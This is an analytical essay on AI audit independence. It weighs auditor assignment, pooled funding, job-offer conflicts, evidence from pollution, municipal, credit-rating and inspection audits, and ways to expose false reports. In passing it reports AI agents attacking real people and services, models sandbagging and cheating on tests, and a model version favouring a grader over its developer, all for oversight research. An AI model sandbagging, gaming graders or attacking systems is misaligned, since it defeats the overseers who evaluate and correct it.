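A more direct remedy is to let developers keep paying auditors but stop them from choosing them. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues discuss having a regulator assign auditors or pay them from a common fund, which researchers have tried in other industries. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse for AI that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to developers that opted in, and pay them from a pool of those developers' fees. The fees would also help new auditing firms enter the market. This would address a problem described in Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on the companies they assess.

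Assignment is most useful against influence that costs the developer nothing, such as an auditor's fear of losing future business if it raises a flag. The developer can't withhold business from an assigned auditor. But the developer could still bribe A for little more than $3 million, so assignment doesn't replace penalties and back-checks.

Assignment may also send a developer a less skilled auditor. If the regulator chose between A and B by coin toss, and this made both honest, their reports would be worth 0.49 per system on average. An honest A's reports are worth 0.66, but if the developer selected A and A suppressed more than about 9% of its flags, they would be worth less than 0.49. A regulator could avoid most of the loss from assigning less skilled auditors by admitting only highly skilled ones to the pool, if there were enough of them.

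The source of the money still matters, because a developer that can opt out of the clearinghouse can threaten to leave if it dislikes the auditors it gets. A few large companies would probably supply most of the fees, so the clearinghouse might have reason to keep them happy. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of leaving, but it would not protect the clearinghouse from politicians. The Federation of American Scientists itself worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

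A fund would also have to pay for computing power, as well as salaries. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) puts the cost of tokens for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach at $400,000, which OpenAI covered. If developers kept supplying the computing power, auditors with guaranteed salaries could still need the developer's help to finish an investigation.

Brundage and colleagues list several ways to fund audits of frontier AI but don't choose among them. Under their plan for private auditors governed by public rules, developers could keep paying the auditors, or a fund could pay them instead. These options would differ greatly in how much influence developers have over auditors.

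### Public auditors for the most serious risks

Stein and colleagues propose a public role in safety-critical tests. This would remove more of the developer's ways to influence the auditor than any of the private schemes, because the developer would neither choose nor pay the auditor, and a law could give the auditor a right of access that the developer can't withdraw. The developer could still apply political pressure, and its job offers might be more tempting, because a developer can usually pay far more than a government.

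Bova and colleagues' model gives some support to this division of work. They compare private auditors under the vigilant scheme with a government regulator that catches unsafe companies equally often. The government regulator does better in the dilemma zone, where it deters all unsafe behaviour because it never relaxes its scrutiny. But it also slows companies down when the risk is low and society would prefer them to move fast. Private auditors mostly stop investing in those cases, since the companies stay unsafe anyway and the auditors would lose their payments. Bova and colleagues count this as an advantage and conclude that private auditors cope better with uncertainty about the risks.

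That conclusion weakens when an accident would hurt many people besides the developer. In the model, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern once such harms are large enough. Private auditors then lose their main advantage over the government, which suggests using public auditors for catastrophic risks and private ones for the rest. The comparison assumes that a government could match private auditors' skill, which may be unrealistic given the hiring problems Brundage and colleagues describe.

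### Job offers and continued access

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents an evaluator called Andy to show what independence rules can miss. Andy co-founded an AI company with his sister, and their father invested in it. Andy then gave his sister his shares and left to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He worries that if his report is critical, he will lose both the job and any future evaluations.

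Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1, the voluntary standard that Transluce will use to document its work at OpenAI. He argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, that it can't stop the hope of future access from influencing current work, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Paying evaluators from a levy would address the conflict of interest from donors. But the job offer would tempt Andy just as much if a regulator had assigned him to the company and paid him from a common fund.

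A job offer from the developer could also be large compared with the penalties on the auditing firm. If Andy earned $300,000 a year, the new job would bring him an extra $4.5 million over five years, before counting the equity. Auditor A, as a firm, expects to lose only $3 million by suppressing a flag. A regulator could bar auditors from working for a developer for several years after auditing it, and bar developers from making offers during an audit. The longer the ban, the fewer people with experience of frontier models would be willing to become auditors, unless the regulator paid them enough to make up for the jobs they couldn't take.

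## What trials and other industries show about selection and payment

Stopping developers from choosing and paying their own auditors is worthwhile only if the auditors then report differently. The best evidence comes from other fields, in audits of factories, town budgets, borrowers and cars.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest study is a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the western Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator.

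The written rules were strict. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. For 233 of them, picked at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

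- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

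The other 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges made surprise visits to plants in both groups. The estimates by Duflo and colleagues imply the following:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
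| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution readings just below the limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings.

These figures give a rough idea of how large the suppression rate s from the worked example can get. Under the old system, auditors hid about 65% of violations on balance (28.8 out of 44.3 points). Under the new one, they hid about 14% (5.4 out of 38.5). Auditor A became worthless to the regulator when s reached 35% and stopped being better than an honest B at about 18%, so a drop this large would make A the right choice again. The comparison is loose because an auditor who invents a reading has no finding to suppress.

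Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The difference between the systems was therefore not just a result of better auditors moving into the new one.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, or 0.11 to 0.14 lower when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest reports led plants to cut pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator ordered or threatened closure, or cut off a plant's utilities, in fewer than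 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

### What the later bonus can separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, for instance, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency, whoever paid the fee. Paying auditors more without checking their work would give them little reason to be honest.

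The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year later. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling from season to season, but when the bonus started, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests the bonus made reports more accurate, beyond the effect of the other changes. It is weaker evidence than the main result because the starting date was not random. The number of audit firms working in the new system also rose from 18 to 27 that year, which could account for some of the jump.

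Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first year, before anyone had promised them money for accuracy. They may have expected the regulator to drop those who did badly in the back-checks, so the result doesn't show that assignment and central payment work without checking. But it suggests that a regulator could get some of the benefit without an elaborate pay formula.

### Choosing an auditor and paying one

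A laboratory experiment comes closer to separating the effects of selection and payment. In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés had students play firms and auditors. Each firm had either good or bad working practices. The auditor saw noisy evidence about them, stated how likely they were to be good, and then reported them as good or bad. A report of good practices earned the firm money, and a wrong report cost a non-profit money.

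In one version, the firm neither chose nor paid the auditor. In another, it paid a fixed fee to an auditor whom the computer had picked. In a third, firms paid the same fee, and one of the two firms in each group could choose between two auditors after seeing how often each had given good reports. The chosen auditor had lower costs and so earned more. A second study repeated all three versions but halved the advantage of being chosen.

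| Share of reports that were favourable | Neither | Firm pays | Firm chooses and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 64% | 60% | 74% |
| Second study | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| Second study, when the evidence pointed to bad practices | 21% | 20% | 42% |

The overall differences in the second study are small enough to be due to chance. But the difference is statistically significant in cases where the firm had less than a one in three chance of being good, based on the evidence, and a regulator should care about those cases most.

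In the first study, auditors in the "neither" and "chooses and pays" versions both put the average chance that the firm was good at 63%, but those in the "chooses and pays" version gave favourable reports 10 percentage points more often. The extra leniency appeared mainly when auditors themselves thought the firm was probably bad. Training auditors to weigh evidence more objectively would do little to reduce this leniency, because it came from what they chose to report and not from how they read the evidence.

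Pensamiento and Valdés attribute part of the leniency to gratitude. In the third version of the second study, when the evidence was unfavourable or ambiguous, auditors who felt a strong obligation to the firm gave it a good report 69% of the time, compared with 42% for those who felt little. Self-interest could also explain some of the leniency. Auditors who had given good reports more than 80% of the time got the better-paid position in 65% of later rounds, and the rest got it in 34% to 42%. A purely selfish auditor would have given every firm a good report, since the expected fine for a wrong one was tiny. Many auditors didn't, so honesty had some influence even among students playing for small sums.

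The finding that payment alone did no harm is encouraging for schemes in which developers pay and a regulator assigns the auditor. But the finding is narrow, because the fee was fixed and the firm could not withhold it, raise it or take its business elsewhere. A developer that can do any of these things has much of the power that comes with choosing its auditor. The experiment also didn't test auditors chosen by the firm but paid by somebody else, which is roughly the position of METR and Transluce in their work for developers. It therefore can't show how lenient such auditors would be, but it gives no reason to think that refusing fees removes the main problem.

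### Random auditors for Italian municipalities

Italy has tried random selection on a national scale. Municipalities used to choose the accountants who audited their budgets, but under a 2011 law, a computer draws the names from a regional list. Each municipality switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, so researchers can compare early and late adopters. The rules on auditors' pay did not change, so the reform mostly isolates the effect of selection.

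The draw broke up relationships between auditors and municipalities. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors’ Conflict of Interest*, calculate that the share of auditors reappointed by the same municipality fell from 57% to 0.3%. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, reports that before the draw, 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Both shares fell to about 1% or less.

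The two studies disagree about what happened to municipal finances. Barone and colleagues find that reported surpluses fell by 34 to 42 euros per resident, and conclude that municipalities began reporting their finances more honestly. Vannutelli finds that surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. Municipalities also collected over 20% more property tax, largely from property that had previously gone untaxed. Vannutelli's results suggest that stricter auditors got mayors to manage money better.

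The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the disagreement. Barone and colleagues include regions with special autonomy, which did not adopt the reform during the period. Vannutelli leaves these out because they set their own fiscal rules. When Barone and colleagues break down one of their estimates, surpluses fall by 86 euros per resident in the comparison with municipalities that never switched, but rise by 13 euros in the comparison between early and late adopters. Two other versions of the second comparison show falls of 7 and 12 euros. The two studies also define the surplus differently. Vannutelli's comparison seems more reliable, which makes the fall in reported surpluses poor evidence that auditors had been hiding deficits.

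Barone and colleagues have a more direct test of honesty. Benford's law describes a pattern in the first digits of naturally occurring figures, with 1 the most common. Invented figures often don't follow it. After the reform, accounts in central and southern Italy moved closer to the pattern, by roughly 3% of the average distance from it, but accounts in the country as a whole did not. The effect was small, though it appeared in the part of Italy where municipalities had reappointed auditors most often.

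Vannutelli found that the reform had larger effects where mayors were more likely to have captured their auditors. The effects also seemed larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still have hoped for a second. Both patterns suggest that auditors had been lenient because they hoped to be appointed again. However, municipal auditors in Italy advise on budgets as well as checking them, so a better budget does not prove that the previous auditor had concealed anything.

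### Credit ratings after borrowers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They originally charged investors for their ratings, then switched to charging the borrowers. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for four years both agencies rated the same bonds but only Moody's charged the borrowers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P started charging issuers too, the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The effect was modest, but it occurred among the bonds where one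 would expect issuers to have the most influence.

Ratings can become higher and still predict default more accurately. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studies the same switch and finds that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies paid by investors, possibly because borrowers share more private information with an agency they pay. Similarly, an examiner who learns more about each candidate but marks generously can rank candidates better while passing too many. An investor can adjust for generous ratings by demanding a higher interest rate, but a safety regulator with a fixed pass mark would approve systems that should have failed.

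More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. A downgrade then costs the agency's own client money, typically about $520,000 a year. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in that cost makes a downgrade 26% less likely in any quarter. Agencies protected their most profitable clients more. The pattern also held after a collapse in commodity prices, when everybody could see which borrowers were in trouble. This suggests that agencies suppressed downgrades, rather than that borrowers hid bad news from them.

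Moody's and S&P paid large settlements to the US government over inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and promised to keep business concerns out of their ratings. Herpfer and Maturana find no sign that the agencies became less protective of clients afterwards. A settlement years after the event, for a different product, is a weaker deterrent than a known chance that somebody will check this year's report.

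Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards the positions of the investors who pay for them, though less so when the rated company's investors are sophisticated. An investor who already owns a bond, for example, would rather it not be downgraded. An insurer that has already covered an AI developer could similarly prefer a favourable audit.

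### Competition among auditors

If clients choose their auditors, competition gives auditors more reason to please them. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) sets out both this argument and a respectable opposing one, that a rating agency's reputation may be worth more to it than any one client.

The growth of Fitch, a third large rating agency, let researchers see which effect was stronger. Becker and Milbourn (2011) reported in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that as Fitch expanded, ratings by Moody's and S&P went up, tracked the market's view of risk less closely and predicted default less accurately. Fitch did not expand at random, so something else about the industries where it grew may have contributed to these changes.

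Vehicle inspections provide far more data. In many places, private garages test cars for emissions or safety, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American facilities. Facilities with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A garage that enforces the standard honestly therefore loses business, which gives it a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers it a bribe.

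Good regulation may not be enough to prevent this. Sweden regulates car inspection heavily and designed its market to discourage lenient testing, but Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, found that stations were more lenient where they faced more competition, using data on 22.5 million tests. Their statistical methods were meant to account for the fact that stations don't open in random places.

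The inspection data support the worry that licensed AI auditors would become lenient if they competed for developers' business. Competition is more promising if auditors compete for a regulator's business instead.

### Reputation and rotation

Reputation does restrain auditors somewhat. Duflo and colleagues note some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's old system. They also expect reputation to work better in concentrated markets, where each auditor has more to lose, but point out that recent American history shows it isn't enough without oversight. In the lending market, the banks that made the rating-linked loans seem to have recognised the problem and charged more when agencies had a stronger conflict of interest. Herpfer and Maturana estimate that investors who later bought the loans adjusted much less for the conflict. Reputation is therefore likely to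 discipline auditors most when well-informed people rely on them, and least when the general public does.

Rotation is a popular remedy because it limits how long an auditor can work for one client. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation may achieve little if clients still choose their auditors. An auditor who has to leave one plant needs another client, and a reputation for leniency helps win one. After the Enron accounting scandal, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory auditor rotation, but Duflo and colleagues note that the reform did not go through. Vannutelli argues that the measures the US did take had limited effect because so few firms audit large companies.

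A new auditor also has to learn about the client from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where this is expensive, as in financial auditing. According to the latest summary of Vannutelli's study, the Italian reform worked better when the assigned auditors had more expertise, and there may be a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping information. The trade-off did not cancel the benefits in Italy. Municipalities with over 5,000 inhabitants, which could be assigned only auditors with previous municipal experience, still improved. But Italy has more than 150,000 qualified accountants, so it could require experience without running out of candidates.

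### What carries over to AI

In all these settings, auditors tended to become more lenient when the audited party could reward them with future business. There is no obvious reason AI auditors would be immune. Many of them care a lot about safety, which may make them more honest than garages, but the students in the experiment also cared somewhat about honesty and still became more lenient. The case for stopping developers from choosing their auditors is therefore fairly strong, and stronger than the case for stopping them from paying auditors a fixed fee.

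The size of the benefit is much harder to generalise to AI audits. In Gujarat, the most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees (about $350) more per audit than the least accurate, and before the trial a plant could reportedly buy a favourable report for $200 to $300. Auditor A in the worked example needed a reward of $47 million per flag, so accuracy pay on the Gujarat scale would be far too small to keep it honest.

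A random draw also does less to keep auditors and developers apart when the pool is small. With four equally qualified auditors, a developer would get the same one twice in a row 25% of the time, compared with the 0.3% reappointment rate in Italy. Most importantly, the auditor could not improve those odds by being lenient, but staff on both sides would still get to know each other. Italy could also insist on expertise, which is harder with a small pool. Assigning an auditor for two or three years, and giving the developer no say in the next appointment, might be a better compromise than a new draw for every model.

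The hardest part of the Gujarat package to copy is its measurable standard. The limit for dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment ten days later. There is no comparable numerical limit for deciding whether a frontier AI system is safe enough. A second auditor can rerun a fixed set of attacks on a model, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether the company's safeguards are adequate. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with each other on such questions, they might give the conventional answer instead of the true one.

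The evidence probably applies better to ordinary AI products than to frontier models. For instance, many employers use software to screen job applicants, and an auditor can calculate how often it rejects people from different groups. A market like that could have enough companies, auditors and measurable results for a regulator to run a trial similar to the one in Gujarat.

There are so few frontier developers that a trial assigning auditors to half of them would show very little. A regulator could instead use the method that Jiang and colleagues used for bonds and have two auditors examine the same system, one chosen by the developer and one by the regulator. If the developer's auditor gave the more favourable report on most of the first 20 systems, that would be useful evidence that auditors are more lenient when the developer chooses them, provided the regulator had matched the two auditors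 for skill and access. Both auditors would know they were being compared, so the difference would probably understate how lenient a developer's chosen auditor is when working alone.

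## Whether a false report on an AI system would be found out

In Gujarat, auditors knew that a second team might soon measure the same chimney. An AI auditor's incentives also depend on the chance that somebody exposes a false report, because the expected value of each penalty is its size multiplied by that chance. In the worked example, the chance was 15%, and the developer could afford to bribe auditor B if the chance fell below 12.5%.

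There is no reliable estimate of the chance that a false AI audit would be exposed. Exposure takes several steps, and the auditor escapes if any of them fails. Suppose the regulator re-examines 20% of the systems that an auditor clears. In 80% of those cases, it can still get the version the auditor tested. It then finds the hidden fault 90% of the time, and in 60% of the cases where it finds the fault, it can show that the auditor knew. The chance of exposure is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 8.6%. These numbers are invented, but they show how easily the chance could fall below what is needed to keep B honest. The regulator could skip the last step by punishing auditors for every fault they miss, but it would then punish honest mistakes too.

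### Repeating the test

The simplest way to check an audit report is to repeat the audit, but the system may have changed since. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users change how they behave. So if a later test finds a fault, the auditor can say that the fault is new.

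The test itself may also be unavailable. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests after AI agents took action against real people during one of them. On 1 October, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. A regulator that needed to repeat such a test quickly in September might have had to wait.

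Two honest teams can get different results. UK AISI once gave a model a cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup error. A team that repeated the test with the right settings might have reported a higher score. UK AISI also treats its counts of models cheating on tests as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some attempts.

Rare faults are even harder to catch. If a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a back-check of 1,000 conversations has a 9.5% chance of finding it, and a back-check of 10,000 has a 63% chance. Finding the fault wouldn't prove that the auditor had hidden it, because an honest auditor who ran 10,000 conversations would have had a 37% chance of missing it.

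A repeat test can also wrongly confirm a report if both teams use a test that is out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Measurement is hardest where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. They considered none useful, but another panel might have been more generous, and it would be hard to say which panel was right.

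### Asking a second auditor

A second auditor may notice something that repeating the first auditor's tests would not reveal. But auditors who use the same tools tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to show how much this matters.

Suppose each of n auditors misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between any two auditors' misses is ρ. The variance of the share of auditors who miss it is

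p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

For independent auditors, the variance would be p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent auditors that the group is worth:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5 between auditors, two are worth 1.33 independent ones, five are worth 1.67 and ten are worth 1.82. Adding more never raises the total above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose votes were worth only about two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges scored text rather than auditing anything, so the figure is only a rough guide for auditors.

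If two auditors each miss 10% of faults and their misses have that correlation, both miss the same 4.9% of faults, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. The second auditor therefore catches only about half of what the first missed.

The benefit of adding a third or a ninth auditor is less clear. If nobody using the same technology can find certain faults, nine auditors could still all miss 4.6% of faults. If faults instead vary smoothly in difficulty, the same pairwise figures imply that nine auditors would all miss only 0.94%. Data on pairs can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers would have to test panels of three or more.

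This is mainly a problem for catching honest mistakes. If the first auditor found a fault and hid it, a second auditor with the same tools is more likely to find it than one whose misses are independent of the first auditor's. With the figures above, the chances are 94% and 90%.

To catch suppression, a regulator should worry more about auditors sharing a payer than sharing tools. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their formula to technology, but it also applies to influence. Suppose two auditors find the same faults and each suppresses 20% of them. If they decide independently, the second would report 80% of the faults that the first suppressed. If both depend on the same developer and their decisions have a correlation of 0.8, the second would report only 16%. A regulator should therefore choose a second auditor with different tools if it fears missed faults, and one with a different source of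 income if it fears suppression.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade audits from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard its evidence is to fake. An audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even if a regulator appointed the auditor, the audit would get a 0 if the auditor ran the developer's model on records that the audited system had written about itself.

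In one model, an internal team with different technology does far better than an outside firm that uses the developer's model family. Of the faults that the audited system missed, the internal team reports 51.6% and the outside firm reports 8.9%, each measured on the kind of fault it is worst at catching. This assumes the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The outside firm would do better only if the internal team reported less than about 10% of what it found, which is possible when an approval worth $50 million depends on the report.

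### Whistleblowers

A repeat test or a second auditor can reveal a fault in an AI system. It is usually harder to establish that the original auditor knew about the fault, but someone on the audit team can do so.

The chance that someone exposes a false report depends on how many people know it is false. If six people know about a suppressed flag and each has an independent 3% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is about 17%. If only the lead tester knows, it is 3%. AI audit teams are often small (METR has just six people inside Anthropic), so a developer could easily guess who had talked, and anyone hoping to work in the industry later would have good reason to stay quiet.

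Confidential access makes whistleblowing riskier, because a team member may have to disclose how the developer trains its models to prove that a lead auditor suppressed a finding. A regulator with a right to see that material could receive the complaint privately, but a journalist or a legislator usually couldn't check it. Even the team may be unsure whether the final report was false if the standards are disputed, for example when one tester thinks a safeguard is dangerously weak and the lead tester disagrees.

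### Later incidents

An incident can expose a fault that every test missed, but it may come too late to affect the auditor's decision. Suppose a hidden fault has a 2% chance of causing a visible incident before the developer replaces the model. If incidents were the only way to expose a false report, an auditor would have to stand to lose $2.5 billion to refuse a $50 million bribe.

Some incidents also go unnoticed. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May 2026 and that independent researchers discovered this only months later. Harm that an unreleased model causes inside a company could be even easier to overlook.

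An investigation with a limited scope could explain an attack without showing whether an earlier audit should have predicted it. For METR's report on the Hugging Face breach, investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But according to MINT Research, which publishes summaries of work on AI oversight, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

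Investigations may get harder. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditors could lose the ability to test models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. In December, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

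A single accident after an auditor clears a system is weak evidence of suppression, since honest auditors miss faults too. In the worked example, A's chance of clearing at least one unsafe system over 20 audits is 18% if it is honest and 63% if it suppresses a fifth of its flags. The difference would be obvious over thousands of audits.

### Checking on suspicion or by schedule

A regulator could decide which reports to check after a tip or an odd result, or it could commit in advance to checking a set share of them. American accountants have tried something like both. They used to review each other's work, and then the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 moved oversight of public-company audits towards a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

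*Audit the Auditors*, by Gao, Lu and Yang, compares simplified versions of the two systems. A project is good or bad with equal probability. The auditor always clears a good project and catches a bad one with probability β, which it can raise by working harder, at a cost of kβ²/2. Someone then checks the reports that cleared a project. A check finds the truth with probability a and costs ca²/2. If it reveals a bad project, the auditor loses L and investors avoid a loss of I.

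The reviewer gets a private clue about the project before deciding how hard to check. Its best choice is

a = (I/c) × (probability that the project is bad, given a clear report and the clue).

The inspector gets no clue but announces a before the auditor starts work. In both systems, the auditor's effort is L/(2k) multiplied by the value of a that it expects when a project is bad. If I/c and L/k are both 0.8, the model's equations give:

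| Who checks | Bad projects the auditor catches | Chance that a check catches one it missed | Bad projects that escape both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer with no useful clue | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Inspector who commits in advance | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Reviewer who always learns the truth | 32% | 80% | 14% |

The reviewer without a useful clue does worst because it has not committed to its checks, which is the problem described earlier. It checks too little, and the auditor works less because it expects this.

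Suppose the reviewer sometimes learns the truth and otherwise learns nothing. With these numbers, fewer bad projects get through under the reviewer than under the inspector if the reviewer learns the truth more than about 27% of the time. After allowing for the cost of checks, investors prefer the reviewer from only about 5%, because it wastes less effort on good projects. A safety regulator should probably give more weight to the 27% threshold. If checks cost twice as much, the two thresholds rise to about 33% and 7%. Making auditors easier to motivate, for instance through larger penalties, also favours the inspector, because the reviewer puts in less effort when it expects the auditor to work harder, while the inspector can commit to checking more.

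For frontier AI, this favours committing to checks in advance. Checks are expensive, and outsiders' clues are poor when the evidence is confidential. The experts best able to interpret a clue may also work for other auditors in the same small market, and might go easy on colleagues who will review them next. *Audit the Auditors* leaves this problem for future research. It also assumes that auditors report truthfully, so it covers only carelessness. But an auditor deciding whether to hide a flag would also care how likely a check is when the system is unsafe.

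A regulator could also use both the lottery suggested earlier and checks prompted by tips. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and such a body could run both systems.

### Deeper access and better records

A second team needs at least the first team's access, or else the two may disagree simply because one could see more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds:

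| Access | What a checker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs, read outputs and try simple attacks |
| Grey-box | Also use some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output |
| White-box | Study the model's inner workings, use them to design stronger attacks, and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Examine code, training data, methods and the developer's own test results |

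Developers worry that white-box access would let someone steal a model. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which a checker can run any process on the model but can't copy its parameters. Outside assessments were still mostly black-box in March 2025, according to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025).

Deeper access matters most for claims that a model *can't* do something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* studied models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Prompting did not reliably bring out their real abilities, but training them on a single correct answer did. A back-checker limited to prompts could therefore easily miss the same hidden abilities as the original auditor. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

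Good records let a checker examine what the auditor saw. Ghanem and Al-Bander rank records by who could have faked them. The weakest are an AI system's statements about itself. Ordinary logs are next, since the company running the system can rewrite them. Signed logs with an outside witness make later changes detectable, and records made inside secure hardware are also hard to fake when they are created.

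Even a genuine record can be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that read only the first 8 megabytes or so of each web file. In 74 cases the file reached that limit exactly, so the company's digital fingerprint may have covered only the first part. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that every important record state what it covers and what it leaves out.

The records should also cover training. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research argues that scheming could appear partway through training and be invisible in the final model. Apollo wants outside assessors to examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. In one scenario Apollo tested on versions of OpenAI's o3, a late version followed the grader's wishes over the developer's 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. Nobody could repeat that comparison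 if OpenAI had kept only the last version.

### A test whose questions the developer could not see

A back-check works better if the developer doesn't know its questions in advance. In August 2026, Google ran a pilot in which it could not see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator could not see the model's weights (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

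The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. According to MINT Research, Google and the evaluator first agreed on the code the enclave would run and who would receive the results. Each side then sent in its encrypted material, and the hardware confirmed that the enclave was running the approved code. AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage leads, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused questions from a safety test, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. AVERI took no payment, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

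The check still required trusting Google, because Google's own services signed and verified the hardware's confirmation and AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code. The model was small enough to fit on a single chip, and Google and AVERI published no safety score. The computing overhead was under 5%, so the main burden was the time spent on legal agreements and code review.

Hidden questions stop the developer from preparing for specific tests, but the auditor can still hide a bad result. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade its results, so a dishonest evaluator in its place could have hidden a bad one. Because the parties choose the recipient in advance, a regulator could require the enclave to send the results to the regulator too. The auditor could then no longer conceal them, though it could still interpret them too favorably.

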